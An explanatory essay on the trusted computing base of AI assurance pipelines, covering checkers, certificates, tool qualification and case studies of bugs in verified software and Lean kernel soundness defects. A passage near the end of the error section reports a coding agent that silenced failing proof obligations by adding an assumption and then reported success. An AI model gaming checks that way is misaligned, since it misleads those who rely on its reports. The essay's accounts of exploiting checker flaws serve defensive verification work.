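# The trusted computing base of an AI assurance pipeline: what must be believed without proof, and how far small test fixtures limit that belief

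## What a trusted computing base is and what an AI assurance pipeline does

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts whose failure could make the system accept a false result. The term comes from computer security, where it originally covered the hardware and software that stop one user of a shared computer from reaching another's data. Engineers now use it for any system that produces verdicts, such as a mathematical proof checker or a software verification tool.

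An AI assurance pipeline is the chain of steps from evidence about an AI system, or about work an AI system produced, to a verdict that other people rely on. The verdict may be that a proof holds, that a neural network stays within a stated bound, or that a model reached a certain score on a safety test. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a framework for AI governance, describes the chain as a flow that turns a governance intent into tested evidence and then into a verified claim. Some steps can go wrong without much harm because a later step catches the error. The steps whose errors nothing catches make up the pipeline's trusted computing base. Anyone who relies on the verdict relies on all of these steps, usually without having heard of them.

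### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

The idea of a trusted computing base is older than the term. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every request to read or change data against a list of what the user may do, then grants or refuses it. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, invoked on every access, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

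Nibaldi (1979) gave the implementation of such a monitor its present name in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE. The concept is useful because, as Nibaldi also noted, a proof that the base is correct covers the whole system if the base contains every mechanism that matters for security, however bad the rest of the software is.

In practice the base tends to grow. Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), often credited with the term "trusted computing base", gives the example of a program that manages a printer's queue. The program has to read files of every security classification to print them, and then delete them. The rules of the time forbade a highly classified program to alter less classified files, since it could leak secrets that way, so designers exempted the printing program. The security kernel, the small core that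 enforced the rules, could then no longer guarantee security by itself. Rushby concluded that anyone who wants a guarantee must verify the kernel together with all the exempted programs, and added that nobody yet had a precise account of what such a proof should show.

The US Department of Defense (1985) made the concept official in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The Department defined the base as all of a computer system's protection mechanisms, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. It rated systems partly by how compact that base was. When engineers added protection to an existing system, the base spread over most of it, which made thorough analysis infeasible and left only test results as evidence. The Department placed such systems in the lower classes because no test procedure for something so complex can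 be exhaustive. The same reasoning applies to AI pipelines with little change.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the trusted computing base as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. The paper also explains how to keep the base small. Deciding whether to grant a request may require searching databases on distant machines, but once those machines have supplied the facts, a very simple program can check that the facts justify the grant. Only that program, with the encryption and keys it uses, has to be in the base.

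### "Trusted" is not praise

In this vocabulary, a part is *trusted* if its failure can break the guarantee, and *trustworthy* if it will not fail. The two properties are independent, so a file-reading routine that nobody has looked at in ten years is still trusted if the verdict depends on it. A shorter list of trusted parts is better because each part is a possible point of failure for the guarantee. *TAIP* follows the international standards bodies in treating a verified claim as the basic unit of trustworthiness. That use of the word is sensible in governance, but a verified claim is only as reliable as the trusted parts that verified it.

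The same reading explains a phrase in *LARK* (2026), which describes a pipeline for checking GPU code written by language models. Its diagram marks everything the AI agents generate as "trusted for nothing". The pipeline is designed so that an agent's mistake cannot produce a false result, so the label implies no judgment of how good the agents are, and nobody needs to make one.

A part of the pipeline is "believed without proof" if an error in it could let a false verdict pass and nothing else in the pipeline checks it. The program that draws charts for a laboratory's dashboard may be full of errors, but it is outside the base because no verdict depends on it. A solver, meaning a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, may do nearly all the work and still be outside the base, provided that something independent checks its answer before anyone relies on it. Years of use, many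 tests or expert review can make it more likely that a part is trustworthy, but they do not move it out of the base, because nothing later in the pipeline would reveal that this evidence was misleading.

What belongs in the trusted computing base also depends on the claim being made. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes AI agents that write proofs about real-time scheduling for Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. If the claim is only that a finished proof is valid, the trusted base is Rocq's kernel, the small part that checks proofs. ProsaBuddy's own audit does not inspect the finished proof directly, so its trusted base also includes the Rocq compiler, the proof commands that agents may use, the libraries, a plugin and the auditing script. A bug in any of these could allow an invalid proof to pass the audit even if the kernel were sound.

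### Basic terms

A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects a claim based on the evidence given. It is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, and *complete* if it never rejects a true claim that comes with valid evidence. Soundness is more demanding in one respect, because it must hold for every piece of evidence anyone could submit, including evidence that is garbled or built to deceive the checker.

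A *specification* is the formal statement of what is to be shown. Checkers work on the specification, not the intention behind it. Tan (2026) separates the two in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* because a checker can be entirely sound with respect to a specification that omits part of what the engineers required.

A *certificate* is evidence, written out step by step, that a small program can check without repeating the search that found it. Certificates matter most for claims of absence. If a solver reports that an attack exists, it can show the attack. If it reports that none exists, there is nothing to look at, as Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out. Philipp gives a miniature case with two yes-or-no variables, x and y, and four conditions:

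1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The claim is that no choice of x and y meets all four conditions. The certificate has two steps. First, x must be true, because if it were false, condition 1 would force y to be true and condition 2 would fail. Second, with x true, condition 3 forces y to be true, and condition 4 fails. Each step lists which conditions to use and in what order, so the checker never has to search. A person could try all four combinations of two variables, but with thousands of variables trying every combination is hopeless, while following the steps can still be practical.

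A *hash* is a short string that a standard algorithm computes from a file. With a good algorithm, nobody can find two different files with the same hash, so the hash can serve as a name for one exact file. A *digital signature* is a string that the holder of a secret key computes from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Lampson and colleagues noted that a reader can fetch a signed message from an untrusted place and still be confident that the signer sent it, though the signature doesn't show whether the message is true.

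A *fixture* is a small fixed test input with a known right answer. Philipp's four conditions with their two-step certificate make a good must-accept fixture. Without condition 4, the claim is false, because setting both x and y to true satisfies the other three. Those three conditions with the old certificate are therefore a must-reject fixture, and a checker that accepts it is unsound. Passing both fixtures shows that a checker is right on those two inputs, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

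### A signed statement and the parts behind it

Suppose a laboratory publishes a signed statement that "the model with hash H has property P", where the model is a neural network that controls a vehicle's brakes. P requires the network to apply at least a certain braking force for every sensor reading in a stated range that puts an obstacle closer than ten metres. Researchers already build statements of this general kind. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) reviews work on "model property cards" that use secure hardware to prove a model's performance, fairness or safety metrics cryptographically. A reader's confidence in the laboratory's statement depends on six parts of the assurance pipeline.

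The *model loader* comes first. It reads the file of weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and uses them to build the structure that the checker will examine. H identifies the file, but P is shown to hold for the structure. If the loader builds something other than what the file describes, the final sentence pairs the hash of one network with a property of another.

The *property file* comes next and holds P in a formal language. Because it is data, *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), a proposal for a formal language in which AI agents do science, lists such things as trusted inputs, separately from trusted code. The Department of Defense's 1985 definition of the trusted computing base makes the same allowance, noting that enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. In the braking example, if an author typed the distance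 in the wrong unit, the proof would be correct but would establish the wrong property. Tan observes that people can record their approval of a formal statement, but that the record does not prove the statement faithful to the requirement.

The *checker* takes the network, the property and a certificate, and accepts or rejects. The solver that found the certificate stays outside the base, even if it is huge, fast and badly written, or newly written by an AI system. If P were a test score, a *grader* would replace the checker. A grader is a script or model that decides whether each answer counts as a success.

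After the checker decides, some *code that prints the verdict* turns the decision into a line of text and an exit code, a number that tells whatever started the program whether it succeeded. This code may be only a few lines long and seem not worth examining. Philipp, whose project has AI agents write checkers together with machine-checked proofs that they are sound, tested deliberately damaged copies of one checker. One copy, with its two exit calls swapped, still passed formal verification but printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate. The proof covered the decision but not the code that reported it. The project has since extended the proof to the point where the program chooses an exit, but the few lines that do the printing remain on its list of trusted parts.

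The *signing service* receives the verdict and signs the sentence. It cannot repeat the check because it has only the text. If a false "verified" reaches it by the usual route, it produces a signature as valid as any other. The service also protects the secret key, and anyone who stole it could sign statements about models that no checker has examined.

The last part of the base is the *reader's own verification program*, which checks the signature against the laboratory's public key, computes the hash of the reader's copy of the model file, and compares it with H. Laboratories can easily leave this program out when they describe the base, because they did not write it. If it checks the signature but skips the hash, the reader may accept a genuine statement about a different model. The reader also needs to have the right public key. The website that hosts the statement and the network that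 delivers it are outside the base, because any change to the statement on the way would invalidate the signature.

The sentence still has value, but the laboratory needs to add conditions to claim it honestly. Philipp states the corresponding guarantee this way: a certified property holds for the input as the trusted parser read it, relative to the frozen specification, assuming only what is on the project's list of trusted items. (A parser is a program that turns a file into the structure a checker works on, and the model loader is one.) The laboratory's sentence needs the same conditions, plus those that come from the signature and the reader's program. Together they are the *residual trust* in the statement, which is what a reader must still believe after running every available check. The six parts are not a complete list, because they all depend on compilers, operating systems and processors,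 and Philipp's project explicitly leaves attacks on that layer out of consideration.

### Two kinds of error

The laboratory's checker can be wrong in two ways, with very different consequences. Suppose first that the braking network has property P but the checker rejects the certificate, perhaps because the checker does not support one kind of proof step. The laboratory wanted to confirm P, so somebody notices at once. Engineers generate a different certificate, run the solver for longer, or extend the checker. At worst they give up and a true statement goes unpublished, but nobody outside the laboratory has come to believe anything false.

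Now suppose that the network lacks the property but the checker accepts. The signing service signs the verdict, the signature is valid, the hash matches, and the reader's program reports success. Everyone has the answer they hoped for and no reason to look again. The error surfaces when a vehicle fails to brake, or when somebody finds the defect in the checker for unrelated reasons. Every earlier statement that relied on the same checker is then in doubt, including the true ones, because the signatures can't show which statements are true.

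Philipp writes that rejecting a correct certificate "costs coverage, never soundness". Lampson and colleagues built their access-control system on the same asymmetry and called it "fail-secure". If an untrusted part breaks, the system may refuse a request it should have granted, but it will not grant one it should have refused. For the same reason, the definition of a trusted computing base mentions only false acceptance. A part that can only cause wrong rejections, such as the solver, is outside the base.

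The asymmetry holds only as long as people read a rejection as the absence of a result. In Philipp's project, a "not certified" verdict carries no claim. If a regulator took the same verdict to mean that the network is unsafe, a wrong rejection would be a false statement, and the trusted base of that statement would include the parts that could cause the error.

The other limit comes from the people, and lately the AI agents, who use the checker. A checker that rejects everything is sound, but nobody would use it for long. Each wrong rejection wastes the user's time and gives them a reason to look for a way around it. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that could not get its proof obligations to pass, so it silenced them by adding an assumption and then reported success.

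## How to list the components a result depends on

The coding agent that silenced its proof obligations changed what its result depended on, and nobody had a list that would have revealed the change. The way to write such a list is to work backwards from the final claim. Working forwards from the model file, as in the account of the braking network, mostly turns up the parts that engineers remember building, and they tend to forget the parts somebody else built.

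### Working backwards from the claim

1. Write down the final claim as the person relying on it will understand it.
2. Find the step that delivered the claim, and note everything that step ran or read, including programs, files, settings and keys.
3. For each item, suppose that it fails in the worst possible way, and ask whether a false claim could then get through.
4. If so, put the item on the list and repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever it ran or read in turn.
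5. If not, write down which later part would stop the false claim, and make sure that this part is on the list.

In step 3, the worst failure is rarely the most likely one. For example, the model loader will most likely fail by crashing, which is harmless, so someone who considers only likely failures will leave it off the list.

Step 5 prevents circular exclusions, such as leaving the checker off the list because a reviewer reads its output, then leaving the reviewer off because the checker has already run. It also saves work, because once the solver is off the list, nobody has to trace libraries that affect the verdict only through the solver. A library that the checker also uses still belongs on the list.

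Sorting the entries into code and inputs helps because they need different safeguards. Engineers can test a program, prove it correct or write a second one to compare with it. A specification or policy can only be compared with what people meant, so people have to review it. A key must be protected or delivered reliably to the person who uses it. Parts that can only cause wrong rejections stay off the list, but noting them shows that somebody considered them.

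For the braking network, the reader's final claim is "the model file on my disk has property P". Working backwards from that claim gives this table.

| Part | Worst failure | Consequence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's verification program | Skips the comparison with hash H | Reader applies a genuine statement to another model | Trusted code |
| Public key, as the reader received it | Belongs to somebody else | Reader accepts a forged statement | Trusted input |
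| Signing service | Signs text that no checker produced | False statement carries a valid signature | Trusted code |
| Secret signing key | A thief copies it | Same | Trusted input |
| Code that prints the verdict | Prints "verified" after a rejection | Service signs a false statement | Trusted code |
| Checker | Accepts an invalid certificate | Same | Trusted code |
| Checker's settings | Switch off part of the check | Unchecked steps count as checked | Trusted input |
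| Property file | Has the wrong unit or range | Valid proof of the wrong property | Trusted input |
| Model loader | Builds a different network | P holds for a network that nobody uses | Trusted code |
| Compilers, operating systems, processors | Change what the programs above do | Any of the above | Trusted code and hardware |
| Solver | Produces a nonsensical certificate | Checker rejects it | Wrong rejection only |
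| Website and network | Alter the statement | Signature check fails | Wrong rejection only |

The last row depends on where the reader got the public key. If the key came from the same website as the statement, anyone who controls the site can replace both, so the website belongs on the list too. The row for the checker's settings is easy to overlook because settings seem routine.

### Published lists

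*Beyond Natural Language* contains an unusually explicit list. Its language, LARA, lets a person or an AI agent write out a research claim with the evidence for it and the known objections. A checker then works out whether the claim survives the objections. Acceptance depends on nine trusted components:

1. the parser and decoder that read the program;
2. the normaliser, which decides when two statements count as the same;
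3. the static checker, which decides what evidence to admit and whether each argument has the support it needs;
4. the validator for the policy, the rules about what counts as support;
5. the checker for objections;
6. the registry of outside proof checkers, with an adapter for each;
7. the compiler that turns the program into a network of arguments and objections;
8. the engine that works out which claims survive;
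9. the diagnostics that locate the reason for a rejection.

The paper lists four trusted inputs separately: the vocabulary, the policy, the registry, and the hashes of the theories the policy allows. A program may use these but cannot define or change them while the checker runs, so an agent cannot loosen the rules that apply to its own claim. The registry is on both lists because its adapters are code and somebody chose which adapters it contains.

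The ninth component is an odd entry under the test in step 3, because a wrong explanation of a rejection would mislead the author but wouldn't by itself let a false claim through. Still, listing an unnecessary component is a less serious mistake than omitting a necessary one. The paper applies the same preference to the certificates in a LARA program, whose reported dependencies must include everything the certificate needed and may include things it didn't.

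LARA also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a component can only cause rejections. Its policy can quarantine doubtful evidence, but if that evidence supported an objection, the objection is removed too, and the claim it had defeated may become justified again. LARA therefore reports "evidence-blocked" for any claim whose status might depend on the quarantined evidence. Any pipeline that filters out bad data before it computes a verdict has the same problem, so its filter belongs on the list.

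A practical way to carry out step 3 is to disable a part and see which defects go undetected. LARA's developers did this with 655 test programs. Without the check that each argument answers its mandatory questions, the checker accepted 18 incomplete programs that it normally rejects. Without the scan for missing objections, it accepted 5, and with the check on the objections themselves also disabled, it accepted those 5 and 32 more. These results show that the three checks belong on the list, but they can't show that any other part can be left off, because the developers planted the defects themselves and a missing part can do less harm than one that misbehaves.

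A list should also state which attackers it leaves out. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that keeps a tamper-evident record of what AI agents do on a personal computer. The trusted part is PunkGo's core, which Zhang calls the kernel. It contains the event log, the budget ledger, the boundary checker, the validator for incoming data and the component that produces proofs about the log. The agents, outside tools, user interfaces and network are untrusted. Zhang also assumes that the kernel's code is correct, that the hardware works and that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

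Zhang also states that PunkGo does not defend against anyone with full administrator access, who could stop the kernel and rebuild the log. On a personal computer that person is usually the owner. The log can therefore support the claim that the agent did not alter the record, but not that the owner left it unaltered, which is the claim an insurer or a court might care about. Zhang calls the kernel "verified" in places, but leaves machine-checked proof of it to future work.

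Tan attaches conditions to each step of an engineering workflow instead of listing parts. A deterministic check can decide whether an AI-written design meets a formal requirement regardless of who produced the design, but the decision is only as reliable as the checker is sound. That soundness is supported by a proof where one exists and by engineering evidence otherwise. Tan's guarantees also hold only for inputs that meet declared conditions, such as correct units and consistency with earlier work, and the record for one step does not cover whether earlier steps deliver such inputs. Tan tried the framework on a 17-step analysis of an aircraft wing spar, in which an AI-written design program passed all 23 checks at the first attempt, but rightly made no claim about the dependability of the workflow as a whole. Collecting the lists for individual steps misses the connections between them,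 so the backward trace has to continue from each step into the one before.

### How much confidence each part needs

An error in any component on the list can invalidate the result, but some errors are more likely than others to go unnoticed. The car and aircraft industries have long addressed this with rules for tool qualification, which means showing that a software tool is good enough for a particular use when nobody will fully check its output.

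ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assigns a tool confidence level (TCL) from two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the rest of the process would prevent or detect the malfunction, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 if it is lower. A TI1 tool is always TCL1, which requires no qualification. A TI2 tool is TCL1 if rated TD1, TCL2 if rated TD2, and TCL3 if rated TD3.

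If the laboratory's checker accepts an invalid certificate, it has failed to detect an error in a network that controls brakes, so its impact is TI2. Its detection grade depends on whether a later step would reveal the error. The signing service receives only text, and the reader's program receives only a signature and a hash, so neither would reveal it. Road tests might expose a network that never brakes, but they cannot cover every sensor reading in property P's range, which is why P is needed. Detection is therefore TD3, and the checker is at TCL3. For parts where a failure is as dangerous as it is in brakes, the standard most strongly recommends validating such a tool or developing it to a safety standard. It less strongly recommends relying on a good record of past use.

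Suppose the laboratory runs a second, independently written checker on every certificate and signs only if both accept. A false acceptance then requires both checkers to be wrong about the same certificate. The laboratory could argue that each checker's detection is TD1 or TD2, which would lower the checker to TCL1 or TCL2. But if both checkers use the same model loader, the loader stays at TCL3, because a loading error would give them the same wrong network. The solver also has impact TI2, but its detection is TD1 because a checker examines everything it produces, so it needs no qualification.

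In aviation, Tan notes, a tool's required qualification level depends on its potential impact and on how critical the software it supports is. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assigns the level, and DO-330 sets out what each of the five levels requires. If the software's failure would be catastrophic, a tool that produces part of it needs level 1, the strictest. For the same software, a tool that can only fail to detect an error needs level 5, or level 4 if engineers use its result to justify skipping other verification or development work.

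The laboratory's checker would thus rank near the bottom of the aviation scale and at the top of the automotive one. The scales are not directly comparable, and they also rest on different reasoning. The checker would rank low under the aviation rule because it can only miss errors made elsewhere, and because other verification normally continues. An AI pipeline may have no other verification of the same property, so the automotive criterion, whether an error would be detected later, is the better guide. Both schemes grade only tools, so neither covers trusted inputs such as the property file.

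### How lists go wrong

In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems (programs that run on several machines and must keep their data consistent) that their developers had formally verified. By reviewing code and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which made servers crash or return wrong results. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted the study's abstract to a mailing list for safety engineers. A day later Faria (2017) replied under the same title that the quotation might mislead, because the researchers had spent more than eight months looking, had specifically sought errors in the systems' core protocols, which the proofs covered, and had found none there.

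The bugs were in the specifications, in the "shim layer" of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system, and in auxiliary tools, such as scripts that start the verifier and print its result. All of these belong to the trusted computing base. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes, adds that a specification may promise too little or too much. IronFleet's, for example, did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once, so a user who assumed it did would have been relying on an unproved property.

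A 2026 case shows how the choice of claim changes the list. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes having another AI agent attack the library, with the theorems and documentation removed so that the agent would not know the code was verified. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

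One bug was in the part that reads archive files, which no theorem covered. It did not compare the size stated in an archive with the actual size of the file, so a tiny archive could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that compiled Lean programs use. A calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow and give far too small a result, and the program would then write past the end of the reserved memory. Lean (2026) fixed this in a release of 14 April and added checks that make similar overflows cause a crash instead of corrupting memory.

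Commenters on Hacker News argued about whether the title was fair. Some pointed out that the bug was in the runtime, not in the kernel that checks proofs, so the theorem still held. Others replied that users run the whole program and don't care which layer fails. The two groups had different claims in mind. The claim "this program can safely open a file from a stranger" depends on both the archive reader and the runtime, while "the theorem is valid" doesn't depend on the archive reader. Anyone working backwards from the claim about opening files would have found the archive reader almost at once, since it is the first code to touch the file.

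The dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen, was angrier. In February 2026 Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography, published *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, which reported vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. The firm objected that Cryspen described libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance".

A week later, Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. The guarantees cover only the verified modules, so users must also trust or test the unverified code, the system libraries, the compiler and the verification tools. Bhargavan gave the example of HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years its developers had twice found errors in the specifications, while users had more often found errors in the roughly 1,800 lines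 of unverified supporting code. Bhargavan attributed two of the libcrux bugs to unverified code, one of them Bhargavan's own mistake, and wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

The auditors replied the same day with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* ("CE Labs" is their name for Cryspen). They reported three errors in the proof material for ML-KEM, a standard key-exchange method meant to resist quantum computers. Two were in the specification, and the simpler one concerns rounding. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before dividing. The compression formula divides by 3,329 and correctly adds 1,664. The decompression formula divides by a power of two but also adds 1,664. In the one-bit case, where the divisor is 2, it turns 0 into 832 instead of 0. The third error was a lemma stating that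 certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

The specification disagrees with the published standard, though Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by saying that the two differ on every input. With an 11-bit input of 0, both formulas give 0. The auditors report that the running code handled both operations correctly, so these errors did not make libcrux compute wrong answers. But a completed proof would have compared correct code with an incorrect specification.

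The auditors' more serious finding was that the default build settings "admitted" the modules that would have exposed the errors, meaning that the tools accepted their proofs without checking them. This explains why nobody had noticed the errors. The auditors found no automated run that turned the checks on, yet Cryspen's status file marked the module with the false lemma as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen requires all the code to be reverified before it merges any proposed change. The two accounts can't both be accurate. The auditors' account is easier to check because they identify the files and settings involved, while Bhargavan describes the policy in general terms.

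The three errors contradict Bhargavan's sentence about verified code if "verified code" includes the specifications and proofs, but not if it means only the code that runs. Either way, a list drawn up from the status file would have omitted the most important trusted input, the setting that decided which proofs the tools checked. A trust manifest, such as the one Philipp's project keeps, has the same weakness if nobody compares it with the build that ran.

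The two sides also disagree about conduct. The auditors say Cryspen blocked their account, closed their proposed fixes and later adopted them. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and to report vulnerabilities privately. In the security policy in its *libcrux 0.0.4* documentation, Cryspen promises public advisories, from February 2026, for every release that fixes bugs. According to Symbolic Software (2026), Cryspen had fixed two more errors the auditors found in its code for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, by March.

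In *Verification Theatre*, the auditors' academic paper on the case, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, is a party to the dispute, but the paper also compares libcrux with Amazon Web Services' verified cryptographic library. Both projects had the same types of failure but managed them differently, including in whether automated builds ran the proofs and how clearly the documentation stated what the proofs covered.

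## Proof checkers: what a small kernel must get right

Cryspen's build accepted some libcrux proofs without checking them. Even when a tool checks a proof, the result depends on the checking program, which researchers have tried to keep small since the 1960s.

They do this in *proof assistants*, programs such as Lean and Rocq. Users get most of their help from *tactics*, programs that search for proof steps. A tactic may be huge and full of errors, or newly written by an AI system. The kernel checks whatever the tactic produces, so the tactic stays outside the trusted computing base, like the solver in the braking example.

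### Two designs for a small kernel

In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, one of the first systems for checking mathematics by computer. Its users wrote out every proof completely, and a simple program checked it line by line. Logicians later called this idea the *de Bruijn criterion*. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check, ideally one simple enough for a sceptic to write. Such a proof is a certificate, like Philipp's two-step example but much longer.

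The other design comes from LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), which Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. Its first version stored whole proofs and kept running out of memory. Milner's group then gave theorems their own data type and allowed only a few functions, one for each rule of logic, to create values of that type. For example, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Other code can call these functions in any order, but the programming language gives it no other way to make a theorem. The system can therefore discard each step once it is done.

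Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants follow the LCF design, while Rocq and Lean meet the de Bruijn criterion. An LCF system leaves nothing to re-check unless it also records its proofs, so someone who receives a proof from a stranger has to run the stranger's code or believe that the stranger ran it. A Lean proof is a file that the recipient can check with a different kernel on a different machine. The Lean manual describes the core logic as simple enough for other people to implement independently.

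In Lean, a proof is an expression and the theorem is the expression's type. For example, the proof of "if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold" is a function that takes a pair, consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the pair in the opposite order. To check the proof, the kernel works out the function's type and compares it with the theorem. Lean also has a statement called False, which should have no proof. Any statement follows from False, so a checker that accepts one proof of False can be made to accept any statement. People who look for soundness defects therefore try to prove False.

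Checking real proofs is harder than this example suggests. The kernel has to decide whether two long expressions are equal, which may mean computing both. It has to work out the rules for every new data type a user defines, and it has to do arithmetic on very large numbers quickly. In the summer of 2026, people found soundness defects in all three areas.

### Lean's ladder of checks

The current edition of Lean's reference manual describes four checks of increasing strength. The check a reader needs depends on whether the proof is *honest*, meaning it may contain mistakes but was not written to deceive, or *malicious*. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Like LARK's label "trusted for nothing", this classification is not a judgment of the AI system.

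The weakest check is a pair of blue tick marks that Lean's editor shows beside a finished theorem. They mean that the kernel accepted a proof of the theorem, given the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in the libraries it imports. They protect well against an unfinished proof or a faulty tactic in the theorem itself. But the ticks also appear when the theorem relies on an earlier one whose author skipped the proof with the placeholder `sorry`. A reader who relies only on the ticks has to believe that the libraries' authors were honest, that their theorems mean what they seem to mean, and that nobody added an unsound axiom.

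The next check is a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three are standard. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and one lets related objects count as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 do. A skipped proof, or anything else somebody assumed, appears in the list as an additional axiom.

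Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) shows why the list is worth reading. It presents a Lean proof of the theorem that is only a few lines long. The proof is invalid, but it has blue ticks beside it. It uses native evaluation, an option that runs a calculation as compiled code and adds the answer as an axiom, instead of having the kernel work through the definitions. For one function, which extracts part of a string, the definition and the compiled code disagreed. When the requested position was extremely far beyond the end of the string, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, from which any statement follows.

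Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method, and noted that the kernel was not at fault. The axiom listing for the "theorem" showed the three standard axioms and a fourth with "native" in its name. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days. According to the Lean manual, tactics that use native evaluation have added a separate axiom for each calculation since version 4.29.0, so the listing also shows how many calculations are accepted without proof. An external checker cannot check those calculations because it has no access to Lean's compiler.

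An axiom listing is reliable only if Lean's own records are. User code can run while Lean builds a project, and some of it can add a theorem to those records without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker guards against this by reading the compiled files and replaying their proofs through the kernel. With the `--fresh` option, it replays the imported libraries as well. It also catches mistakes in Lean's bookkeeping, such as those that arise when several proofs are in progress at once. But it assumes that the compiled files are well formed, and an attacker could craft one that isn't. An attacker may not even need a malformed file, because building the project runs the attacker's code, and any later check on that machine may then give false results.

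The strongest check, a tool called comparator, is meant for that situation. The person who wants the proof writes a *challenge* file, which contains the theorem but no proof. Somebody else submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps the submitted code away from the rest of the machine, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it then checks three things:

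1. the theorem in the solution is identical to the one in the challenge, including every definition that it uses;
2. the proof uses only the axioms that the challenger permits;
3. every kernel that the challenger has switched on accepts the proof.

For submissions that may be malicious, the Lean manual recommends `--paranoid`, which runs several independently written kernels. Lean now comes with five: the official kernel, the independent checkers nanoda and lean4lean, and con-leche and con-ron, whose developers have proved them sound. An older edition of the manual described a comparator that used only the official kernel, and listed proof marketplaces and prize competitions as the cases that need it. The current edition adds "unaligned AI" to that list.

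Users of comparator must still take several things on trust. Lean's own list includes the soundness of the logic, the correctness of comparator itself, the security of the sandbox, and the absence of a defect that affects all the kernels. The tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, adds the operating system and the hardware. It also warns against compiling the solution before running the tool, because doing so could alter the challenge file so that comparator checks for a different theorem.

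The person who writes the challenge must also be trusted. Some challenges leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, such as the answer "true" or "false" to an open conjecture. According to the documentation, a solver can fill the blank with the conjecture itself and then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this because the proof is correct. The developers therefore require a further check of every filled-in definition, possibly by a person.

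### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it in nearly a century. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof skipped no steps, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

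In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian, a user of the discussion site Tildes, excerpts an account of the case by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and a new release of Lean came out the same day.

The defect was in the code that handles new data types. A Lean user can define a type that contains another type built from itself, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To work out the rules for such a tree, the kernel generates a helper type, a version of "list" that can only hold these trees. Types can also take parameters, and a parameter is *phantom* if nothing stored in the type mentions it. The helper type omitted phantom parameters, and the kernel checked only the helper type, so it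 never checked what the user had supplied for them. A malicious proof could supply an expression that made no sense and use it to derive False.

Ordinary users could not have triggered this by accident, because the part of Lean that reads source files checks these arguments. An attacker had to run a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. Comparator does not block this attack, because the bad definition survives the export. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July, attackers could exploit the defect even against people who used comparator. The repair makes the kernel check the arguments before they disappear.

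Nanoda checked the arguments correctly but had a separate defect, unrelated to phantom parameters. When a proof takes a field out of a record, the expression names the record's type, and the older nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this defect, and a fix was available about a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof put an expression that exploited nanoda's defect in a place the official kernel did not check, so both checkers accepted the proof.

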